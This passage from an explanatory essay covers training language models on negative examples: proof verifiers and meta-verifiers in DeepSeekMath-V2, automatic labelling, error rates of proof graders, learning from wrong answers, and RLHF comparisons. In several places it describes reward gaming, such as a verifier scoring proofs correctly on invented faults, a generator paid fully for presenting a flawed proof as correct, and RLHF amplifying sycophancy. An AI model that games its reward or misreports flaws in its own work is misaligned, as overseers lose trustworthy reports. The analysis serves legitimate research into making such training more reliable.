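If the expert gave 0, for example, the verifier earns 1 for predicting 0, a half for predicting 0.5, and nothing for predicting 1.

This formula penalises both kinds of mistake equally: the verifier gets zero reward for passing a fatally flawed proof or for rejecting a perfect one. Suppose that, on the evidence, a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Accepting it has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for giving the middle score and 0.4 for rejecting it, so the verifier does best by accepting. The training therefore rewards accuracy on proofs like those in the sample and gives no special weight to catching flawed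 proofs.

### The right score for the wrong reasons

The reward also does not depend on the content of the analysis. Suppose a proof divides by *a* − *b*, which may be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier could miss this error, wrongly report that an induction has no base case, and still earn the full reward by giving the proof 0. This could not happen with the marks in PRM800K, because a verifier that marks the wrong step as an error disagrees with the human mark for that step.

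Invented faults make the verifier much less useful, because a generator that tries to repair its proof will work on the wrong part. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They used these marks to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges analyses instead of proofs, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the example, the correct score of 0 still gives a factor of 1, but the invented fault gives a factor of 0, so the verifier receives no reward.

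On proofs held back from training, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. The average would probably have risen somewhat even if the analyses had not really improved. Fresh expert marks would have been stronger evidence.

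Wrong reasons are a common problem in other proof graders too. In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5's 73% rejection rate for invalid proofs falls to 55% if its explanation and the location of the error also have to match the experts' notes. By that standard, about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on the wrong reasons. (A model made these comparisons as well.)

The meta-verifier's instructions limit it to checking the faults that an analysis reports. If the analysis reports none, the meta-verifier must accept that part of it, even when the proof contains obvious errors. This does no harm while an expert's score is available, because a verifier that gives 1 to a fatally flawed proof loses its whole reward anyway, but there is no such safeguard without the expert's score.

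The same applies to the generator, which Shao and colleagues trained on the verifier's scores. The generator writes a proof and then an analysis of that proof. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-analysis for the other 24%. If the proof is fatally flawed, the generator earns 0.24 for identifying the flaw and nothing for presenting the proof as correct. But if the verifier misses the flaw too, presenting the proof as correct earns the full reward of 1.

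### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first sped up the work by giving the experts several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. They noticed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that the meta-verifier could do the confirming. This led to an automatic procedure:

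1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed fault, the proof receives 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to an expert or out of the training set.

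In an example with *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, the proof again divides by *a* − *b*. Five analyses report no errors and give it 1. Two cite the division and give it 0. The eighth gives it 0.5 because it wrongly reports a missing base case.

The meta-verifier checks each of the three critical analyses five times. Four checks confirm the first complaint about the division, three confirm the second complaint about it, and only one confirms the complaint about the base case. Two valid analyses therefore gave the lowest score, 0. Because *k* is 2, the proof receives 0, although a majority vote among the eight analyses would have passed it.

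If only two of the five checks had confirmed the second complaint, a single valid analysis would have remained. One is too few for a label of 0, and the confirmed fault rules out a label of 1, so the proof would have gone to an expert or been left out of the training set. If none of the eight analyses had noticed the division, the proof would have received a label of 1.

This procedure replaced the experts completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they publish no agreement rate and no values for *n*, *m* and *k*.

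The procedure can teach the verifier something new because eight analyses together find more errors than a single analysis does. In the example, a single analysis had about a one-in-four chance of catching the division. Training on the label 0 rewards the verifier for catching it every time.

### Errors that no analysis finds

The procedure misses an error if every analysis misses it. If each analysis has an independent chance *p* of reporting the error, all *n* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

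| Chance that one analysis reports the error | All 8 miss it | All 64 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | practically never |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0% | always | always |

More analyses therefore help a great deal with errors that the verifier sometimes detects, but don't help with errors it never detects. An error also goes uncaught if the verifier reports it but the meta-verifier regularly fails to confirm that it is an error.

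False problem statements can produce errors of this sort. In *QEDBENCH*, one algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the submitted proofs 0 for that reason, but the language models acting as judges missed the problem and rewarded them. Asking a model 64 times will not catch the error if it assumes every time that the problem statement is true.

Once a flawed proof is labeled 1, the next round of training gives the verifier the full reward for overlooking the flaw and no reward for finding it and scoring the proof 0. Experts can't correct the label, because they receive only proofs in which the procedure has found a possible fault. In DeepSeek's system, the verifier and the generator also start each round from versions of the same model, so the generator may well make the kinds of mistakes that the verifier tends to miss.

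Experts could still estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the proofs labelled 1, just as they could test a finished generator.

One can also create flawed proofs whose faults are known in advance. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to olympiad problems, choosing errors that should lower the grade by a given number of points. They made 48 flawed solutions by hand and had a language model produce many more. Experts graded a sample of 50 from the model on a scale from 0 to 7, and 83% of the intended grades were within one point of theirs. Training a grader on this material brought its grades closer to the experts'. The labels don't depend on a verifier finding the error, but they cover only the kinds of error that a person or model inserted.

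### Which results experts graded

Mathematicians graded the proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 produced for three competitions. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six problems, and on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and earned partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the easier half, it did better than the Google DeepMind system that had won olympiad gold, and on the harder half its score was close to that system's.

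The competition results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64, and for the unsolved ones the system usually identified real faults in its own work. This is encouraging evidence about the verifier, but it comes from only 24 problems and the best proof for each. It doesn't measure how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof.

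The system's own verifier graded the other results. On 91 problems that DeepSeek assembled, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 olympiad, its proofs improved as it revised them. These comparisons favour DeepSeekMath-V2, because it was trained to score well with this verifier and the other models were not. If the verifier regularly misses some type of error, the generator may have learned to make that error without lowering its scores.

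### How often proof graders accept wrong proofs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, measured how often language models accept wrong proofs. They also studied the principle behind DeepSeek's repeated checks, which is to reject a proof if any check finds a fault. They found that this catches more errors as the number of checks grows, whereas adding checks hardly helps under a majority vote.

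The reason is that most checks miss a subtle error. If a single check has a 30% chance of finding it, a majority of nine checks will find it only about 10% of the time, but at least one of the nine will find it 96% of the time. The method works only if false alarms are rare, since a single one is enough to reject a correct proof. Huang and colleagues found that they are rare in stronger models but common in weaker ones.

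Their best method first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. This takes at most seven checks, compared with DeepSeek's 64. They tested it on olympiad proofs graded by experts, counting only proofs with full marks as correct. With GPT-5-mini as the checker, the share of wrong proofs accepted fell from 34% with a single check to 18%, but the share of correct proofs rejected rose from 8% to 15%.

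Tests on research mathematics are much smaller. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that examines each step and confirms a suspected flaw before reporting it. The agent caught all ten invalid proofs in a test set and approved eight of the eleven valid ones. Three simpler graders repeatedly accepted invalid proofs from the same set.

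| Grader | Test proofs | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | olympiad | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, up to seven checks | olympiad | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 (Kong and colleagues) | advanced university | 27% | 21% |
| Step-by-step agent | research | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

The agent's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a grader that accepts a quarter of all wrong proofs would still reject ten in a row about 6% of the time.

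The experts' grades are not perfect either. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that experts had given full marks and GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error the experts had missed in nine proofs, had objected to something minor in another nine, and had made a nonsensical objection in two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Tests against expert grades may therefore make the best model graders look too strict. The review covered only proofs that the models had rejected, so it couldn't reveal errors that both the experts and the models had missed.

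Ospanov and colleagues found that two experts grading 48 olympiad solutions gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Someone who wants to use an accepted proof needs a different figure, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas that a model judge had accepted. Between 17% and 33% were wrong, depending on which model had written them. In runs with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the open-source system *QED* (2026) accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs on research problems, and experts confirmed all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the true share that are wrong could still be as high as 16%.

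The share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on the generator as well as the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 27% of wrong proofs and 79% of correct ones, as GPT-5.5 did on the university-level proofs. If half of the proofs are correct, about 25% of those it accepts will be wrong. If the problems are so hard that only one proof in ten is correct, the figure rises to 75% with the same grader.

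## Training language models on wrong answers

Wrong answers can help train language models that answer questions, as well as models that grade answers. In two experiments from 2025, wrong answers alone produced large gains. Neither experiment needed new expert labels, because the questions came with answer keys.

### Subtracting a model of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret trained one copy of a language model on questions with correct answers and another on questions with incorrect answers. The second copy receives no penalty and learns to produce wrong answers in the same way as the first learns to produce right ones.

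To answer a multiple-choice question, both copies calculate the log-likelihood of each option. This is the logarithm of the probability the copy gives to the option's text, here averaged over its characters. Values closer to zero mean more likely text. The system subtracts the second copy's value from the first's and picks the option with the largest difference.

One of the training questions asks which substance is a compound. With invented log-likelihoods, the calculation could look like this:

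| Option | Copy trained on right answers | Copy trained on wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sodium | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| chlorine | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| table salt | −0.8 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| salt water | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The first copy alone would choose salt water, which is a mixture. But salt water is also the most likely option for the second copy, so the subtraction removes its narrow lead and the system correctly chooses table salt.

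Hamdan and Yuret tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a short text.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
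| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the gain came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, with only eight more training updates. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Correct answers were hardly necessary, since accuracy rose in much the same way when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the original, untrained model.

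### Near misses

The idea that the best negative examples are near misses goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 thesis. Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy-block structures. If a structure differed from an arch only in that its two posts touched, the program could infer that an arch needs a gap between them.

Hamdan and Yuret compared three sources of wrong answers for the second copy. For the question about compounds, these gave answers such as "salt water" (a wrong option from the same question), "reduce the energy requirements" (from another science question) and "is playing the piano" (from HellaSwag). Wrong options from the same question worked best, but even the unrelated HellaSwag text raised accuracy to about 70%, from 66.3% with correct answers alone.

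One possible reason is that a copy trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question. Its log-likelihood then mostly measures how common an option's wording is, and subtracting it keeps the system from choosing an option just because it is a common phrase. If so, part of the improvement comes from how the system scores options and has little to do with learning about errors.

### Released knowledge or recognisable style?

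A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much of the science needed for the test. Hamdan and Yuret therefore argue that the model already had the knowledge, and that the negative examples made it usable. They also found that training on wrong answers made the second copy less likely to give the correct answers to test questions, although this training included no correct answers.

The rival explanation is that wrong options share a style. Exam writers may, for example, make wrong options shorter or vaguer than right ones. The second copy could learn this style from a few hundred examples and recognise it in the test, which comes from the same source. HellaSwag is particularly open to this objection because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones.

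The experiments with other kinds of wrong answers suggest that style is not the whole explanation. HellaSwag endings helped even though they don't share the style of wrong science options, but they account for only about 4 of the 15 points that negative examples added. Wrong answers to other science questions, which do share that style, helped less than wrong options from the same question. If only style mattered, both kinds of science answers should have helped about equally.

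But these controls don't rule out style as a large part of the explanation. A copy trained on irrelevant answers may mainly learn to detect irrelevance, which is easier than detecting a subtle difference in wording. A more direct test would be to hide the questions and see how often the system still picks the right options.

Hamdan and Yuret tested the method only on multiple choice, and they note that a system made of two copies can't easily generate text. Multiple choice also makes the task easier, because the near misses are already written and the right answer is always among the options. They suggest using the method to detect hallucinations, but a detector would have to judge an answer without a correct one to compare it with.

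Near misses have since helped models that write out full solutions. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. In one example, a scoring model rated such a solution slightly above a correct one. Di and colleagues then trained other models to prefer correct solutions over these wrong ones. Across seven sets of questions, this improved the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.03%, even though it had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Of the ways they tried to obtain wrong solutions, only this one improved all three models they tested.

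Choosing convincing wrong solutions for experts to label, as OpenAI did for PRM800K, has a similar benefit. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that well-designed wrong options can also make multiple-choice questions more useful in reinforcement learning, although a model may still guess the right option.

### Penalising a model's own mistakes

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program compares their final answers with a key. Training makes solutions with right answers more likely and those with wrong answers less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by rewarding right answers and another only by penalising wrong ones. Each version trained on 7,500 competition problems, writing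 eight solutions to a problem at a time.

They compared these versions with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use both rewards and penalties. They tested them all on competition problems from MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC23, and measured *pass@k*, the percentage of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
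|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

On MATH, penalties alone improved first-attempt accuracy almost as much as PPO did. They also preserved the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), while rewards alone reduced it by nearly six points. The pass@256 differences on the other tests are less reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

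### Where the probability goes

A language model gives each possible next token a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities. For simplicity, suppose it does this for whole answers. The probability of answer *i* is then

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer *w*, and training changes the scores in the direction that lowers *p*_w fastest. The derivative of *p*_w is *p*_w(1 − *p*_w) with respect to the score of *w*, and −*p*_w*p*ᵢ with respect to the score of any other answer *i*. Training therefore lowers the score of *w* and raises every other score, changing each in proportion to the size of the corresponding derivative.

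Say the question is 7 × 8 and the model answers 54. With a step size of 1, one penalty has these effects:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (penalised) | 50% | −0.25 | 41.0% |
| 56 (right) | 30% | +0.15 | 36.7% |
| 48 | 15% | +0.075 | 17.0% |
| 63 | 5% | +0.025 | 5.4% |

The penalty contains no information about which of the other answers is right. The probability of 56 rises most because it was already the next most likely answer. If the right answer had been the least likely of the four, it would have gained only 0.4 points, while the wrong answer 48 gained 2.

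A reward does the opposite, raising the score of the answer the model gave and lowering the scores of all the others. Problems often have several correct solutions, and rewarding one makes the others less likely. This explains why the version trained only on rewards did worse when given many attempts.

In theory, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones have the same goal. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones by the same amount. The results differ because training uses a small sample of solutions. Rewards make the specific correct solutions in that sample more likely to appear in the next one, while penalties spread probability from the sampled wrong solutions over everything else the model might have written.

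Penalising one wrong answer can also make another more likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 80%, the right answer with 5%, and two other wrong answers with 10% and 5%. If it gives the 10% answer and training penalises that answer with the same step size as before, the 80% answer rises to 81.9% and the right answer falls to 4.7%. The model gives the 80% answer much more often, and penalising that answer makes the right one more likely, so the right answer still gains on average, but slowly.

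Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether the same account explains penalties within PPO and GRPO. At several points during training, they calculated whether the penalties alone would make the finished model's responses more likely. The penalties did have this effect in a method that used only penalties to make a model forget certain information. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties worked against the changes that the rewards produced, which Wang and colleagues suggest keeps the model trying alternatives. Studying penalties on their own may therefore not show what they contribute to training that also uses rewards.

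### Other models and longer training

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined when they continued training on penalties alone for hundreds of updates. Adding rewards at a tenth of their usual weight prevented this decline, and the resulting model solved 76.6% of MATH problems on the first attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, likewise reduced the weight of rewards in GRPO to a tenth. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 on MATH rose from 76.5% to 77.2%, and pass@16 from 90.3% to 92.8%. The comparison at 256 attempts is unclear because the new version scored 94.5%, but the paper reports both 92.4% and 95.0% for ordinary GRPO. Making the model's output equally random in another way lowered the scores, so greater randomness alone doesn't explain the gains.

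However, when Yu and colleagues trained the version with weak rewards twice under identical settings, one run collapsed after about 78 updates. They attribute such collapses to wrong answers that the model is very confident in, because these can become more probable when penalties dominate, as in the 80% example.

Results also vary between models. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried rewards alone and penalties alone on three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each helped, but less than both together. With a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using either alone made it worse. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the model trained on penalties alone did not improve steadily and eventually produced garbled text, while rewards alone led the model to guess answers without working them out. These results limit Zhu and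 colleagues' finding to certain models, but they support giving penalties more weight than rewards, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

### When only the rejections are reliable

Penalties have a further advantage when a verifier, such as the public tests for a computer program, accepts many wrong answers but almost never rejects a right one. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but in Xu, He and colleagues' *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), about 21% of the programs that passed the public tests in CodeContests, a set of programming problems, were also wrong. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reward some errors.

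Xu and colleagues penalised the programs that failed and gave no direct reward to those that passed. They ignored any problem where all 16 attempts failed, because failures alone don't indicate where the probability should go instead. They used stronger penalties when more attempts passed.

With Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, the penalties raised pass@512 from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. But pass@1 rose only from 25.0% to 26.9% with penalties, compared with 37.2% for GRPO. Penalties were much better than GRPO for someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check them properly, but much worse if the first attempt has to work.

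Xu and colleagues conclude that their method enables the model to solve problems it could not solve before, but their evidence does not fully support this. If the original model finds a certain solution once in 5,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of finding it in 512 attempts. Training may have made such rare solutions more common without adding anything new.

### Penalising what was right

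When a program checks only the final answer, it penalises every step of a wrong solution, including the correct ones. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined this in models that answer questions by searching for documents several times. The study counted a search step as probably correct if successful attempts at the same question had also found all the documents that step found. By this measure, about 44% of the intermediate steps that training penalised in Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct.

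Ordinary GRPO training also collapsed after 58 of 205 updates, and the model began to produce garbled text. Wu and colleagues observed that penalties outweighed rewards for most of the training. When an answer in good English contains one wrong name, the penalty applies to the English too, and without enough rewards nothing keeps the model close to coherent language.

Wu and colleagues reduced the penalties for steps that were probably correct and strengthened the rewards for right final answers enough to balance the penalties. Training no longer collapsed, and the average score on seven sets of questions rose from 49.2 to 56.7. This method has much the same purpose as PRM800K's step marks, but it needs no human labels because it uses the model's own successful attempts to identify useful steps.

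Near misses make the problem worse because they share most of their content with correct solutions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes pairs of right and wrong attempts that are almost identical, so penalising the wrong one also lowers the probability of text in the right one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that such penalties can make correct answers less likely during training. *ResRL* (2026) proposes penalising only those features of a wrong solution that correct ones lack. A near miss is therefore most useful when the training method can identify where it goes wrong. Hamdan and Yuret's method partly does this, because text to which both copies assign the same probability cancels out in the subtraction.

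### What the starting model has to know

Both experiments depend on a pretrained model that already ranks good answers fairly high. In Zhu and colleagues' method, a penalty raises the right answer's score in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, so an answer with a 30% chance gains noticeably but one with a one-in-a-million chance hardly gains at all. In Hamdan and Yuret's method, the few hundred wrong answers don't include the facts that distinguish table salt from salt water, so the model must have learned them in pretraining.

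Qwen2.5-Math-7B met this condition on MATH, where it solved 96.9% of the problems within 256 attempts before this training. Penalties made right answers more frequent but left that percentage unchanged.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows more clearly that training can bring out an ability a model already has. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long phase of reasoning, and it gets 94.5% on MATH at the first attempt when it uses that phase. They trained it to answer without the phase. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while rewards alone did not improve it. The model certainly had the ability before this training, whereas Hamdan and Yuret could only infer that the ability was already present in their work.

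If the model has no useful ranking of the possible answers, as with the birthday of someone missing from its training data, penalising one wrong answer mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, one correct solution from an expert may therefore help more than many penalties.

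## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what comparisons tell the learner

Automatically penalising wrong answers requires an answer key or a program that checks answers, and most questions people ask a chatbot come with neither. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead pick the better of two answers from the model, and the model learns from their choices.

### From comparisons to a new model

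The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers in pairs and record which one they prefer.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher.
4. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

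Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard formulas for the last two steps. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores *r* of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

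Suppose a rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" The reward model scores Canberra 0.2 and Sydney 0.8, which gives the rater's choice a probability of 35%. A training step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount, in proportion to the missing 65%. With a step size of 0.5, and assuming the scores can change independently, Canberra rises to 0.52 and Sydney falls to 0.48. The reward model now gives the rater's choice a probability of 51%.

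In the last step, training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the old one. A large β means a weak penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × *e*^(β*r*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the starting model's answers.

### Where a rejected answer loses probability

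Suppose that, over many comparisons, raters prefer Canberra to Sydney 80% of the time and Sydney to Melbourne 60% of the time. The reward gaps are then ln 4 and ln 1.5. With Sydney's reward set to 0 and β = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Multiplier *e*^*r* | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.39 | 30% | 4.00 | 65.5% |
| Sydney | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 27.3% |
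| Melbourne | −0.41 | 20% | 0.67 | 7.3% |

Sydney loses probability because its multiplier is below the average of 1.83. An answer that usually loses comparisons can still gain probability if its multiplier is above the average. If a weaker model starts with 5% for Canberra, 35% for Sydney and 60% for Melbourne, the average multiplier is only 0.95, and Sydney rises to 36.8% even though raters choose Canberra over it four times out of five. A program with an answer key would have marked Sydney wrong in both cases.

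Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, leaves out the reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives 1/β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the language model's probabilities, so the model can be trained directly on the comparisons. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even when both become less likely. Both methods learn from the same comparisons and share the limits of that data.

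### The argument from the theorems

Karbasi and colleagues proved that labelled errors make hallucination detection possible for every countable list of languages, and they say this helps explain why RLHF has been indispensable. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that negative examples let a generator combine validity with breadth, and they call this "further theoretical evidence of the benefits of post-training with human feedback". Both papers reason that the theory supports RLHF because RLHF supplies negative examples, which provably make something possible that positive examples alone do not.

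The theorems show that the claim about negative examples is true in the limit. The claim about RLHF has much weaker support. Both theorems assume a stream that eventually labels every false string as false, and comparisons don't provide such labels. Karbasi and colleagues list feedback "beyond explicit labeling" among their open questions, and comparisons are feedback of that kind. One of the two works they cite for RLHF's use of explicit negative examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learns from a program that checks formal proofs, not from people's preferences.

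The detection theorem also concerns a detector, while RLHF produces a generator. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a generator can learn without negative examples to eventually produce only valid text. The detection theorem could at most support the reward model, if the reward model could tell true answers from false ones.

### What a comparison leaves open

When a rater who never prefers a false answer to a true one chooses A over B, the choice rules out only the case where A is false and B is true. Both answers may be true, both may be false, or only A may be true. If the question is what the capital of Australia is and the options are "Sydney" and "Melbourne", the rater still has to pick one, and the data then contain a false answer marked as preferred. The rater also has to reject a true answer when the options are "Canberra" and "Canberra, about 280 kilometres from Sydney".

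More comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is.

From comparisons, the reward model can learn only how answers rank. If it ranks ten answers correctly, and raters always place true answers above false ones, the boundary between true and false can still lie in any of 11 places, including above the best answer and below the worst. Finding it requires correctness labels, but the ranking reduces the number needed from ten to at most four, because each well-chosen label rules out about half of the remaining places.

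The one-hole class shows that the detection theorem fails if comparisons replace labels. Suppose raters compare every pair of numbers, never prefer an incorrect number to a correct one, and always prefer the other number to 5. Either 5 is the hole, or there is no hole and raters like 5 least. A model that can produce every number hallucinates in the first case but not the second, yet the comparisons are identical. No detector can be right in both cases, however many comparisons it receives, unless it knows something about how raters choose between two correct numbers. A single label marking 5 as correct or incorrect would distinguish the two cases.

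Forced choices lose other information too. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a clear preference and a forced choice by someone undecided look the same in the data. Asking many raters helps in part, because an even split shows a near tie, though not whether both answers are good or both are bad.

A group's preferences may not form an order. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that no reward model can represent such a cycle. Majority votes on whether each answer is correct can't produce a cycle, because each vote concerns a single answer.

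### Feedback that comes closer to a label

A small change to the question supplies the missing boundary. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject all the answers they see. They fix the reward of this "reject all" option at 0, so that a positive score means a rater is more likely to choose the answer than to reject everything. Here is how that could look for two prompts, with invented percentages:

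| Prompt | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 19% | 5% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 75% | −1.3 | −2.7 |

In both rows, 80% of the raters who chose an answer chose A. An ordinary reward model would treat the two prompts alike, although raters find both answers to the hard prompt unacceptable.

When a system generates many answers and returns the one with the highest score, that answer may only be the least bad of a poor set. Rho and Lee found that such failures more than doubled as the number of answers rose from 1 to 32. Letting the system decline when no answer scored high enough cut them by 70%. But their test case was the sentiment of film reviews, and "acceptable" meant acceptable to a rater, who could accept a false answer to a factual question.

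Some datasets already record rejections of this kind. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has raters mark "neither response is valid" if, for instance, neither gives a correct answer. In an earlier dataset in the series, this mark was the closest thing to a negative label, but the pairs that carried it were removed before training, according to Rho and Lee.

Rubrics contain more labels, but turning them into pairs can discard many of them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions by whether they attempt an answer, whether the documents support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete, in that order. The first difference decides which answer wins. If the documents can't answer the question, declining to answer beats any attempt. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference. The researchers discarded the rest as ties,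 so comparing two equally wrong answers adds no pair to the data. The losing answer is a negative example when correctness decides the pair, but it may contain no errors when completeness does.

A mark of correct or incorrect on a single statement is the closest match to the theorems. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked individual claims from language models' answers against evidence, and marked the wrong words in claims that the evidence refuted. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the sets of labels agreed on 94%. These two were given the passage used for the original judgement, so the agreement doesn't show whether the first three had found the right evidence. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, or $75,000 for 10,000 claims.

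Expert grades for whole proofs, like those used in DeepSeekMath-V2, are also absolute. A grade of 0 means that a proof is fatally flawed, whether or not a better one exists.

### Pairs known only to differ

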